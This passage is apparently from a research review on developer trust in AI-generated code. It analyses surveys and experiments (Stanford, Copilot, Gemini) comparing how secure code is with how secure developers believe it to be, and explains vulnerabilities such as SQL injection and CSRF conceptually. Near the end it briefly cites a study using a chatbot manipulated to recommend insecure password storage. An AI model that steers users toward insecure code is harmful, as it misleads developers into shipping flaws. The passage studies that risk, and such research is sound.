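Respondents saw both versions of each question on the same page, always with the human version first, which made the comparison obvious and may have exaggerated the gap. They may also have pictured different kinds of work for the two versions, such as a small fix by a familiar colleague and a sprawling change by an agent. The survey therefore records what reviewers say about authorship, but it can't isolate the effect of authorship as a label experiment can.

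The answers still contradict the idea that reviewers question AI code less. Of the respondents, 61.1 per cent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request, 27.6 per cent the same amount and 11.3 per cent less. A similar share, 10.9 per cent, had higher trust in AI-authored pull requests, but they were not necessarily the same people who required less evidence.

Respondents reported using an average of 2.90 methods to verify complicated logic in AI-authored pull requests, compared with 3.03 in human-authored ones. For AI-authored pull requests, more of them said they ran or inspected tests (65.0 per cent, against 52.1 per cent), and fewer said they asked for clarification (50.0 per cent, against 70.9 per cent).

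These are respondents' own accounts of what they do, and actual practice can be laxer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 study of software projects by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. The reason could be overload, lack of interest in the changes, or confidence in the code.

The companion paper *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents did not reject pull requests simply because an AI had written them. Their willingness to review depended on whether the change was limited in scope, came with a clear rationale and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The paper seems to use the same survey, since it also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so it probably does not add independent evidence.

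### Why ratings of quality can't stand in for ratings of security

The trust question in *Plausible Is Not Enough* was about correctness, so the 64.9 per cent who trusted AI less did not necessarily think its code was less secure. Of the 158 respondents who described AI-authored pull requests as harder to approve, only 15 (9.5 per cent) mentioned security, safety or compliance in their written answers, while 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 46 mentioned code that looks right but is wrong.

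The experiments have the same limitation. Singh and colleagues measured whether reviewers accepted correct and incorrect revisions, and Khojah and colleagues measured reading time but did not collect ratings of quality or security. Two reviewers might both approve the sign-up query that allows SQL injection, even if one distrusts AI and checks the query's logic line by line while the other trusts AI and suggests a better variable name.

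Labels could also affect judgements of security more than judgements of correctness. A competent reviewer can often find a logical error by working through an example, so the label hardly matters. Judging security takes specialist knowledge that many reviewers lack, so they may rely more on what they have heard about the author. The lack of a detectable label effect in Singh and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect on judgements of security.

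A direct test would use a secure and an insecure version of the same function, each labeled "human" for some reviewers and "AI" for others. Reviewers would rate the code's security and look for vulnerabilities. Their ratings would show whether they believe AI code is more secure, and the share of vulnerabilities they found under each label would show whether they question AI code less. Comparing each reviewer's ratings with the vulnerabilities they found would show whether reviewers who believe AI code is more secure also question it less.

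### Developers who asked for the code themselves

Even a perfect label experiment would leave out the people the claim is mainly about, developers who use AI assistants. Reviewers in these studies judged finished code that someone else had submitted. A developer using an assistant has usually chosen the tool, written the prompt and waited for the result because she wants to finish something. If she rejects the suggestion, she has to write the code herself or try another prompt, whereas a reviewer in an experiment can reject code with almost no extra work.

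She also knows more about the code's purpose than an outside reviewer, which could help or hurt. She may quickly notice that the assistant misunderstood her. But if she forgot to ask for protection against malicious input, she may check the code against the same incomplete idea and miss the problem. Khojah's participants did something similar when they treated the prompt as a list of requirements.

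A developer may also judge code she requested from an AI more like her own work than like a stranger's, especially once she has edited it. Researchers can't study her confidence in that code by varying what they tell her about who wrote it, because she already knows. They need an experiment with a control group instead.

A developer's opinion of the code can also depend on who she thinks will check it next. Khojah's participants were divided over whether the original developer or the reviewer was responsible for verifying AI-generated code. If each leaves the security check to the other, a vulnerability can get past both, even if both distrust AI.

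## The Stanford experiment on AI assistance and confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Stanford University in which some programmers had an AI assistant and others did not. The researchers checked everyone's code for vulnerabilities and asked the programmers how secure they thought their code was. Compared with the control group, programmers with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks but were more confident in their code on all five.

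Later researchers have relied heavily on these results. *HiLDe* (2025), a study of how programmers steer generated code, based its design most directly on this experiment. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of published studies, still lists the experiment's findings as less secure code and more overconfidence.

The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. Perry and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2022 and last revised it in December 2023. A few figures differ slightly between versions.

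### Participants and set-up

The researchers recruited 54 people at two large American universities and four companies. Seven failed a short test of reading code or quit, leaving 47. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but made them twice as likely to join the AI group as the control group because they wanted plenty of data on how people use an AI assistant. The AI group had 33 people and the control group only 14.

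Undergraduates made up 66 per cent of participants, graduate students 19 per cent and professionals 15 per cent. The paper's list of participants shows that six of the seven professionals had the assistant and one was in the control group. A similar share of each group had taken a security class (10 of the 33 people with the assistant and 4 of the 14 without it). The control group had more programming experience, with a median of six years against four.

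Participants had up to two hours and could search the web. The instructions described the problems as "security-related", so participants had more reason to think about attackers than a developer with an ordinary task would. The assistant was in a separate panel, where people typed a prompt and could copy the result into their editor. They could also change the model's temperature, which controls how varied its output is.

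The analysis covers five tasks:

- Encrypt and decrypt a piece of text in Python with a given key.
- Sign a message in Python with ECDSA, a method that lets recipients check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.
- Open a file in Python, but only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`.
- Add a student's name and age to a database, in JavaScript.
- Turn a whole number into text with commas in C, so that 7000000 becomes "7,000,000".

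A sixth task asked participants to display a user's text in a web browser. The researchers dropped it because the wording was so vague that many participants opened a pop-up message, which avoided the security problem.

Two of the researchers read every solution, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. They used this list to define what counted as secure, partially secure or insecure for each task, so they set the standards after seeing the solutions. When they disagreed, a third researcher joined them and the majority decided. The researchers do not describe hiding from the graders which group had written each solution.

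Participants then rated statements about each task. One was "I think I solved this task securely", according to Perry and colleagues' lecture slides on the study. People in the AI group also rated "I trusted the AI to produce secure code".

### How secure the solutions were

| Task | Secure, AI group | Secure, control group | Common problem in the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | Trivial ciphers, no protection against tampering |
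| Signing | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | Unsafe source of random numbers |
| File path | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | Paths that lead out of the folder |
| Database | 13 of 33 (39%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | SQL injection |
| Number in C | 7 of 33 (21%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | Integer overflow |

On the database task, 36 per cent of the AI group wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7 per cent of the control group. The assistant often built the query by joining text, as in the sign-up example, instead of using placeholders. One participant asked for a function to add the inputs to a table, received a query built from joined text and copied it into the editor.

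In the signing task, the most common mistake came from the choice of library, a package of ready-made code. Each ECDSA signature normally needs a new secret number, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the signing key. Over 60 per cent of the AI group used a library with an unsafe source of random numbers, even though its documentation includes a security warning. Perry and colleagues think the control group did better partly because its members read documentation, while the AI group relied on the assistant.

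The signing percentages also include people whose answers the researchers could not grade. Eleven of the 33 people in the AI group and 2 of the 14 in the control group left the answer blank, wrote code that did not run, or used a library the graders could not identify, and none of these answers count as secure. Among the graded answers, 1 of 22 was secure with the assistant and 3 of 12 were secure without it.

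On the file-path task, the assistant's code often checked only that a path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the program opens a file outside the folder. The check also misses symlinks, which are shortcuts inside the folder that point somewhere else. To prevent both attacks, the program has to find where a path leads before deciding whether to open it. Some participants who solved the task already knew this, and others found it on the web.

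Long experience did not always help. A participant with 44 years of programming experience received signing code that crashed because a line was missing. He added the line and wrote tests, which passed, but they only checked whether the code worked, and he submitted it with a security flaw. Another participant, who had 48 years of experience and had taken a security class, asked the assistant for encryption code. The code encrypted the text properly but did not return the authentication tag, a value that lets the recipient detect tampering, and he submitted it that way.

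On the C task, equal shares of the two groups wrote secure code, but only people in the AI group made integer overflow mistakes, which happen when a number doesn't fit in the space the computer reserves for it. The assistant's code handled negative numbers by multiplying them by −1, which fails for −2,147,483,648 because the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647.

A grade of "secure" means little on this task because a program can avoid vulnerabilities by doing less. None of the seven secure answers in the AI group did what the task asked. Three did not work, three printed the number instead of returning it, and one left out the commas. In the control group, one of the three secure answers was fully correct. The assistant also handled C poorly and often returned JavaScript or Go instead.

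In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues studied only C code and used a different OpenAI model. Perry and colleagues describe that result as inconclusive too, and argue that studies need to cover several programming languages.

The researchers also used the screen recordings to trace each mistake in the AI group to its source. For example, 30 per cent of the group had an SQL injection flaw that came from the assistant, and 6 per cent had one that did not. But a participant who copied an insecure query might have written an equally insecure one alone, and only a comparison with the control group can show how often that would have happened.

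### How firm the security result is

A few people make a large difference in these comparisons. The control group's 21 per cent on the signing task represents three people, and if two of them had chosen another library, the figure would have been 7 per cent.

Perry and colleagues tested the main differences with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and allows for groups of unequal size. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The AI group gave insecure answers significantly more often on the encryption and database tasks. It also used trivial ciphers (p < 0.01) and made integer overflow mistakes (p < 0.02) significantly more often. Its lower shares of secure answers for signing and file paths were not statistically significant, with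 p-values of 0.1.

Whether these results are statistically significant depends partly on the choice of test. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious and suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for SQL injection and about 0.1 for insecure encryption. The range of plausible effects is also very wide. The AI group's rate of SQL injection was 29 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 52 points by Welch's method.

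The researchers also ran a logistic regression for each task. This method estimates how the assistant changes the odds of a secure answer while taking account of security classes, student status and years of programming. It is useful here because the control group had more experience. The estimated effect of the assistant was negative on every task, but the evidence was weaker than in the simple comparisons:

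| Task | p-value for the assistant's effect |
|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.046 |
| Signing | 0.159 |
| File path | 0.386 |
| Database | 0.070 |
| Number in C | 0.848 |

Only the encryption result has a p-value below 0.05, although the text of the 2022 version describes the database result as significant too. Running several tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance, so researchers often use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for these five, and none of the results meets that threshold.

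The regression for signing is hardly usable because only four people in the whole experiment solved that task securely, and the model has four factors to explain those four successes. Its estimate for student status is −23, with a standard error of about 3,487, so the data can't determine the number.

The assistant may still have made people's code less secure. The p-value of 0.070 for the database task is only somewhat weaker evidence than the 0.046 for encryption, and an experiment with 14 people in the control group could easily miss a real effect. The screen recordings also show people accepting flawed code that the assistant suggested, which is a plausible way for it to have caused harm. The experiment gives moderate evidence that this model made code less secure on these tasks, but a poor estimate of how much.

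Perry and colleagues wrote in the 2022 abstract of *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that people with the assistant produced "significantly less secure code". The word "significantly" is missing from the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, but it still appears elsewhere, for example in the summary of the experiment in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

### How secure participants thought their code was

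On all five tasks, the AI group rated its code as more secure, on average, than the control group rated its own. The AI group's code was less secure on four tasks and equally secure on the fifth, so better code can't explain the extra confidence. If both differences are real, the assistant raised overconfidence by more than it raised confidence on those four tasks. Perry and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of people who believed their code was secure, so the gap can't be expressed in percentage points.

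The gap in confidence between people with and without the assistant was larger among those who wrote insecure code than among those who wrote secure code. On the encryption task, people whose code was insecure rated its security 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they didn't.

The paper gives p-values for vulnerabilities but no statistical test of the difference in self-assessed security. Its statement that people with the assistant were "more likely to believe they wrote secure code" therefore describes only this sample, and readers can't tell from the paper how easily chance could have produced the difference. Policy papers cite this part of the result as evidence of automation bias.

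The same 47 people rated all five tasks, so finding the same direction on each is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. If three or four modest people landed in the control group by chance, they would have lowered its average on every task. The comparison among insecure answers is weaker still. Only three people in the control group wrote encryption code that the researchers graded insecure, so the average of 2.0 probably comes from three ratings. On the database task, only one person in the control group wrote insecure code.

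People with the assistant also overestimated how correct their code was. On the encryption, signing and C tasks, those who answered incorrectly rated their answers as more correct than control participants who answered incorrectly did, although the difference on the signing task was small. The assistant may therefore have raised confidence in general, perhaps because its code looks finished, without giving people any particular belief about security.

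### Trust in the assistant and the role of skill

On average, people in the AI group leaned towards trusting the assistant to write secure code. On every task, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more than those who gave secure ones. On the file-path task, the average trust rating was 3.9 among people with insecure answers and 1.3 among people with secure ones (4.0 and 1.5 in the published version). On the signing task, the averages were 3.44 and 1.0.

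The lower figures in these contrasts come from very few people. In the AI group, three people solved the file-path task securely and only one solved the signing task securely, so the average of 1.0 for the signing task is a single person's rating.

Differences in skill could explain why participants who trusted the assistant more wrote less secure code, even if trust didn't make them careless. Someone who knows about symlinks will notice that the assistant's code doesn't handle them, and so will trust the assistant less and fix the problem, while someone who has never heard of symlinks will see nothing wrong.

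Suppose, for illustration, that 100 developers use an assistant and 40 of them have security training. Trained developers write secure code 80 per cent of the time and untrained ones 20 per cent of the time, whether or not they trust the assistant. Trained developers also trust it less.

| Invented group | Trust the assistant | Secure answers | Do not trust it | Secure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
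| Trained | 10 | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| Untrained | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Everyone | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 26 (65%) |

Overall, developers who distrust the assistant are more than twice as likely to write secure code, even though trust does not affect the security of anyone's code. Persuading the untrained developers to distrust the assistant would therefore not make their code more secure.

The Stanford data give some support to this explanation. In the regressions, people who had taken a security class were more likely to write secure code on the encryption and file-path tasks (p-values of 0.049 and 0.017). Perry and colleagues do not report whether trust still predicted insecure code among people with the same training, and the AI group had only 10 trained people, too few to test this reliably.

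Another possibility is that catching the assistant's security mistakes made some participants distrust it, since they rated their trust after the work. To test whether trust affects security, researchers would have to change people's trust before they start, for instance by telling some of them that the assistant had failed a security audit.

### Copying and editing the assistant's code

The researchers also measured reliance, which is closer to the second half of the claim, that developers question AI code less. They counted how often people copied the assistant's output into their own editor:

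| Task | Outputs copied, without security experience | Outputs copied, with security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| File path | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number in C | 0% | 0% |

Participants with security experience copied much less from the assistant on the encryption and database tasks, but about as much as other participants on the remaining tasks. The encryption and database results fit the idea that people who know less about security accept more from the assistant.

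Each copying rate is a share of the assistant's outputs, and people sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task. Someone who tried four or five prompts and then copied the last result without reading it would have a copying rate of only about 22 per cent. The low rates therefore can't show how many people accepted the assistant's code unchecked. They also leave out anyone who read the output and retyped the idea.

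To capture some of that influence, Perry and colleagues measured how far each final answer differed from the assistant's closest output. They found that 86 per cent of secure responses needed significant edits (87 per cent in the published version), and suggest that users may need to make informed changes to get secure code. Insecure and partially secure answers ranged from near copies to heavily changed code, so heavy editing did not guarantee security.

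This measure can't distinguish repairing the assistant's code from ignoring it, because a person who wrote the whole solution alone would also submit code very different from the assistant's output. Seven of the 31 secure answers in the AI group were on the C task, where nobody copied any output, so these probably reflect abandoning the assistant more than correcting it.

Participants who changed the assistant's settings gave fewer insecure answers on most tasks. On the encryption task, 20 per cent of those who changed the temperature wrote insecure code, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not. The researchers note that a higher temperature might itself help, or that people who are comfortable with programming tools might be more likely both to adjust settings and to write secure code.

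Some participants repeatedly used the assistant's output as their next prompt until the code worked. Such prompts were common among those whose results participants used, but much less common among those that led to a secure answer. A library the assistant chose in its first reply could stay in the code through every later version, and one participant kept the insecure signing library this way.

### What the experiment did not ask

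Participants rated their own finished answers, and those with the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to be secure. No survey question had them compare AI code with human code, so the experiment doesn't measure how common it is to believe that AI code is more secure.

Participants rated their own code without knowing how anyone else had answered, and the researchers compared the two groups' ratings afterwards. Summaries of the result make this easy to miss. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* describes participants with assistants as "believing to have written more secure code". A reader could take this to mean that they thought their code was more secure than code written without AI, but they made no such comparison.

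One comment does come close to a comparative belief. An undergraduate who described herself as very weak at JavaScript said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". She was comparing the assistant with herself, and she may well have been right about JavaScript in general. But an assistant can be better at JavaScript than a beginner and still write a query that allows SQL injection.

Another participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions", which is usually a good sign in security code but doesn't help if the library itself is unsafe. Someone else was unsure whether an encryption key had to be a prime number and planned to test the code later, but would "trust my AI for now". This participant had doubts and postponed the check, so the comment is poor evidence that thinking highly of AI code causes people to question it less.

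The control group did not rate its trust in AI, so the study can't show whether using the assistant for two hours made people trust AI code more or less.

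## Newer experiments on confidence and actual security

The Stanford experiment had only 14 people in its control group and tested an early model. Two 2026 experiments used newer assistants and larger control groups, and measured both how secure developers thought their code was and how secure it actually was. In both, developers overrated the security of their code with and without AI, and neither experiment gives good evidence that the assistant made them overrate it more.

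### Two security tasks with GitHub Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional Java developers two programming tasks each, one to do with GitHub Copilot and the other without AI. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and offered a chat window as well as line completions. The researchers hired the developers through the online marketplace Freelancer and told them their code would be evaluated for correctness and security.

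Each task used a security API, a ready-made set of functions for a job such as encryption. In one task, developers used Java's JSSE library to open an encrypted connection to a server. In the other, they used Google's version of OAuth to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. OAuth lets a program read someone's data without learning their password.

Each developer gave one rating with Copilot and one without, so a few unusually modest people could not distort the comparison as easily as in the Stanford study. Half the developers had Copilot for the JSSE task and half for the OAuth task, and the researchers also varied the task order.

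Copilot helped developers complete the tasks. All the JSSE solutions worked, but developers with Copilot averaged 14 minutes, compared with 26 for those without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

Two reviewers then checked the code for known misuses of these APIs and found at least one in every solution they examined. All 44 JSSE solutions left out hostname verification. When a program connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate to prove its identity. Without hostname verification, the program checks that the certificate is genuine but not that it belongs to the bank. An attacker who intercepts the connection can therefore impersonate the bank with a genuine certificate for their own website. Testing the program against the real server won't reveal this flaw, because the connection works normally.

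Of the 44 JSSE solutions, 37 also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or specified no version. In the OAuth task, no solution included the "state" value that lets a program confirm that a reply belongs to the request it sent.

Copilot made little difference to these mistakes. Two developers without it wrote JSSE code that accepted any certificate, compared with one developer who had it. Two developers without Copilot sent OAuth data over an unencrypted connection, which nobody with it did. But since every solution failed, the experiment couldn't have shown Copilot lowering the share of secure solutions, even if it does so on easier tasks.

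### How many developers noticed

After each task, developers rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely" on a five-point scale. The published percentages convert into these counts, with 22 people for each task and condition:

| Task and condition | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSSE with Copilot | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JSSE without Copilot | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| OAuth with Copilot | 17 | 3 | 2 |
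| OAuth without Copilot | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Both tasks with Copilot | 31 | 10 | 3 |
| Both tasks without Copilot | 31 | 5 | 8 |

Mousavi and colleagues treat disagreement as recognising that the code was insecure. By that measure, developers recognised the problem eight times without Copilot and three times with it. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on the ratings, so the difference is only weak evidence that Copilot makes flaws harder to notice. It is still not significant when the two tasks are combined (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.2, treating all 88 ratings as independent).

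The difference disappears if we count the people who agreed that their code was secure, because there were 31 in each condition. Developers with Copilot disagreed less often only because they chose the neutral answer more often. A neutral answer could mean "moderately secure" or "I can't tell", and the second is a sensible answer from a developer who has just accepted code she didn't write, hardly a sign of overconfidence.

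Overconfidence, measured as the share of participants who believed their code was secure minus the share whose code was secure, was about 70 percentage points both with and without Copilot. With so few ratings, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 19 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point effect from Copilot.

Confidence seems to have depended more on the person than on the tool. The 22 developers who used Copilot for JSSE did OAuth without it. For each task, 14 of them agreed that their code was secure, as did 17 of the other 22 developers. The published totals don't show whether the same individuals were confident both times, but we would expect this pattern if some developers are generally surer of their work than others.

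The OAuth counts are harder to interpret than the JSSE counts. Everyone rated their OAuth solution, but the reviewers checked its security only if the code worked or needed just minor adjustments. Without Copilot, 14 people agreed that they had solved the task securely, but only ten had fully working code, so at least four were wrong about having solved it at all. Some of the five who disagreed may have meant that they hadn't solved the task, not that they had noticed a security flaw. Far fewer people failed to finish with Copilot, which could explain why only two Copilot users disagreed. On the JSSE task, where everybody's code worked, the comparison is one person against three.

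### What developers asked Copilot

Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in a prompt, although all 44 knew that the researchers would assess it. Five of the seven had copied the mention from the task description. The other two raised security deliberately, and both had rated their familiarity with it as high or very high.

One of these two got the OAuth code working and then asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot gave several recommendations, including encrypted storage for credentials, but the developer ended the task without fixing any of the flaws. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and write the JSSE code. Copilot's first answer contained all three kinds of JSSE mistake, including accepting any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot corrected the certificate problem after the developer asked it to double-check.

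Lack of time probably doesn't explain why so few people asked. The developers had two hours for both tasks, but the average times add up to only 76 minutes for one half of the group and 49 for the other. However, they earned a fixed fee, so they had a reason to stop once the code ran.

To see what a simple request could have achieved, the researchers reopened 38 saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the JSSE chats, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and the one case in which the code accepted any certificate. It added hostname verification in 42 per cent of cases and recommended it in 45 per cent of the rest. Those percentages would fit 19 chats, with eight in which Copilot added verification, five in which it only recommended it and six in which it neither fixed nor mentioned the problem.

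The request helped much less with the OAuth code. Copilot advised keeping secrets out of the code and encrypting stored access tokens. It also suggested hidden files or restricted file permissions for the tokens, which the researchers consider inadequate. It never mentioned the missing state value. A developer who asked for such a review might fix a few flaws and conclude that the rest of the code was safe. The researchers made these requests themselves after the experiment, so they did not measure how a review affects a developer's confidence.

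### Free and paid Gemini

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, studied 159 developers hired through Upwork, another freelance marketplace. They divided the developers into three groups of 53. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Participants had two days to finish a small website in Python on their own computers. Its users could register, log in, and add or delete links to their other web pages. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to security.

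The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five security problems it avoided: SQL injection, insecure password storage, improper input validation, cross-site scripting (XSS) and cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Improper input validation means accepting data without checking that it has the right form. XSS lets one user enter text that runs as code in another user's browser. CSRF lets a malicious web page make a logged-in user's browser send a request she never intended, such as one to delete all her links.

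| Result | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average security score (0 to 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Average self-assessed security (1 to 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to XSS | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
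| Open to CSRF | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The security scores and flaw rates cover the 138 people whose solutions worked. The self-assessments seem to cover the same people, because the averages of 5.41 and 5.48 are possible with whole-number ratings from 41 and 50 people, respectively, but neither is possible with ratings from 53.

Developers in every group rated the security of their code above 5 on average, on a scale where 7 meant "totally secure", but the typical solution avoided only about two of the five security problems. Only seven of the 138 solutions were protected against CSRF, so about 95 per cent had at least one vulnerability.

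The developers' accounts suggest why they were so confident. When asked about security practices, 19 mentioned preventing SQL injection, but only four mentioned CSRF and two mentioned XSS. Nobody reported difficulty with CSRF, though almost everyone's code was vulnerable to it. Developers who have protected the passwords and the database may have dealt with every danger they know about, and so rate their code as secure. This explanation applies equally to developers with and without AI.

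Gemini users did better mainly on password storage and SQL injection. Gemini may explain part of the difference, since one developer said it corrected their placeholder syntax for a database query. But another said that the code Gemini first gave for registration and login stored passwords as plain text.

### How firm the Gemini results are

Jost and colleagues compared the three groups using logistic regression, controlling for programming experience, security experience, workload and participants' confidence in their security skills. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

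In the main regression, users of paid Gemini had 1.54 times the odds of avoiding each problem compared with people without AI (p = 0.025), but the p-value rose to 0.065 after the researchers adjusted for comparing the three groups in pairs. The researchers also report that paid Gemini raised security scores by 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.8 to 14.9 and a p-value of 0.06. That interval and p-value are inconsistent, because an interval that far above zero should come with a p-value well below 0.05.

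The paper's main finding is that developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but the paper gives two sizes for this effect. In the text, an extra standard deviation of experience, or about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding each problem by 1.43, while in the results table the figure is 1.23. For a developer who would otherwise avoid 30 per cent of the problems, the larger figure would raise this to 38 per cent and the smaller to about 35 per cent. The text and table also differ on the effect of security experience, so the paper may combine results from two versions of the model. Both estimates for programming experience are statistically significant, but the relationship is weak, with a raw correlation of 0.2 between experience and security score, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation.

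Security experience did not help. People who had it scored 1.95 on average, against 2.20 for people without it, although the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that the experienced developers may have been overconfident and paid less attention. They collected the self-assessments needed to test this, but report them only for the three groups as a whole. They also counted as experienced anyone who had taken a security course or worked on security in their spare time, so the category may be a poor measure of skill.

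The researchers had no recordings of participants' work and relied on them to report which tools they had used. They excluded seven people in the no-AI group who admitted using AI. If others in that group used it without saying so, the true difference between the groups could be larger than the measured one.

### Why developers trusted Gemini

People who used Gemini also rated how much they trusted it to generate secure code, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The averages were 4.20 for the free version and 4.06 for the paid one, close to the middle of the scale. Their general trust in Gemini was a little higher, at 4.85 and 4.76. Neither difference between the versions was statistically significant.

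These developers rated their finished code well above 5, so they seem to have thought it more secure than Gemini's usual output. The two scales have different labels, and a one-point gap has no exact meaning. Still, the gap is what we would expect if the developers believed they had caught the assistant's mistakes. On average, they reported adopting a little over half of its suggestions.

The survey asked separately why people trusted Gemini's suggestions and why they did not, so one person could answer both. The most common reason for trust, given by 41 people, was that they could assess the suggestions using their own knowledge or other sources. Seventeen said the suggestions were mostly correct or worked as expected, 12 mentioned the explanations, and 10 mentioned the training data. Six trusted Gemini because Google makes it, and four because it gave references. Two trusted it more because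 it was the paid version, which one of them expected to generate good code.

Code can be insecure even when most of these reasons for trust hold. A function that deletes links can work as expected, come with a clear explanation from a famous company's product, and still be open to CSRF. Checking the code is a better reason for trust, but only if the developer knows what to look for. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

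Twenty-six people distrusted Gemini because of suggestions that did not work, and seven because of its training data, which others had given as a reason to trust it. Twenty-two people specifically distrusted its suggestions about security.

Twenty-four people said they had checked Gemini's suggestions because they did not trust them. Forty-one, probably including some of the same people, said they trusted Gemini partly because they could check its suggestions, so high trust did not always come with less questioning, at least by the developers' own account. Unlike the Stanford researchers, Jost and colleagues don't report whether people who trusted the AI more wrote less secure code.

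### Whether AI raised overconfidence

On average, developers with Gemini rated their own code as more secure than developers without AI rated theirs, and their security scores were also higher. With each scale converted to percentages, self-assessed security was 3 points higher with free Gemini than without AI and 4 points higher with the paid version, while security scores were 5 and 9 points higher. By this calculation, developers with Gemini were slightly less overconfident than those without AI.

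That conversion is crude, because someone who rates her code 4 out of 7 isn't claiming that it avoids half of the five problems on the researchers' list. The paper also gives no significance test for the self-assessments, so the small rise in confidence could be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemini reduced overconfidence, and it doesn't suggest that Gemini increased it.

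In the Stanford experiment, people with the assistant were also more confident, but their code was less secure on most tasks. Newer models may write better code, which would justify some of the extra confidence. The tasks, programming languages and participants differed too, so comparing the experiments can't show how much the models have improved.

The evidence that developers are overconfident is much stronger than the evidence that AI makes them more so. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, developers using Copilot claimed in 31 of 44 ratings that they had solved a task securely, but no solution the researchers checked was secure. The developers made this claim equally often without Copilot, so the result is not evidence that Copilot increased their confidence. Teaching developers to distrust AI would not by itself correct the problem, because they also overestimate the security of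 code they write alone.

Participants in both experiments were told to think about security, which employers don't always ask of developers. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such instructions by asking 21 students and 80 freelancers to write code that stores passwords. They told some participants to use AI, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both and some to do neither. The security instruction significantly improved the security of the freelancers' code, and also telling them to use AI did not reduce this benefit. Participants said they were sceptical of what AI tools told them about security, but they still often copied the tools' code. Developers who aren't reminded about security may therefore write less secure code than those in the Copilot and Gemini experiments, though it is unclear whether they would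 also be less confident in it.

### Patches and coding agents

Developers can also be wrong about code they have repaired. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on "fake fixes", changes that pass the tests a developer can see but leave the vulnerability in place. Participants will repair some programs with AI and others without it, and hidden tests will then attack the repaired programs in new ways. In a pilot with eight PhD students, eight of 16 repairs with GPT-4o-mini were secure, compared with seven of 16 without it. The pilot found two fake fixes, both made without AI.

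Those numbers are far too small to show an effect, and the researchers still expect AI to produce more fake fixes in the main study, which they plan to run with 60 freelancers. Pilot participants who knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities trusted the assistant's output and did little to verify it. The planned survey asks how helpful people found the assistant, but not whether they think the repair is secure. Adding that question would let the researchers count how many people thought a fake fix was secure.

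None of these experiments compared developers using coding agents with a control group on both confidence and security. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) reports 22 per cent more vulnerabilities than with traditional coding, but that figure comes from a simulation of programming by conversation. Bappy and colleagues observed 15 engineers, all of whom had AI assistance. Results for chat and completion tools may not carry over to agents, because a developer who pastes a function from a chat window has at least seen it, while one who asks an agent for a whole feature may read only its summary and the test results. She could be more confident because the tests pass, or less confident because she knows she hasn't read the code.

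Control groups are also becoming harder to recruit. In a trial run for the Gemini experiment, one developer quit after learning they would have to work without AI, so the researchers stopped telling participants about the different groups. Of the 47 people who completed the task without AI, 34 said they would have liked to have it. Mousavi and colleagues excluded five developers for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task they were meant to do alone.

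In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) used a chatbot manipulated to recommend an insecure way to store passwords. Of the developers they warned, 32 per cent still accepted weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure.

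## Experiments with deliberately insecure suggestions

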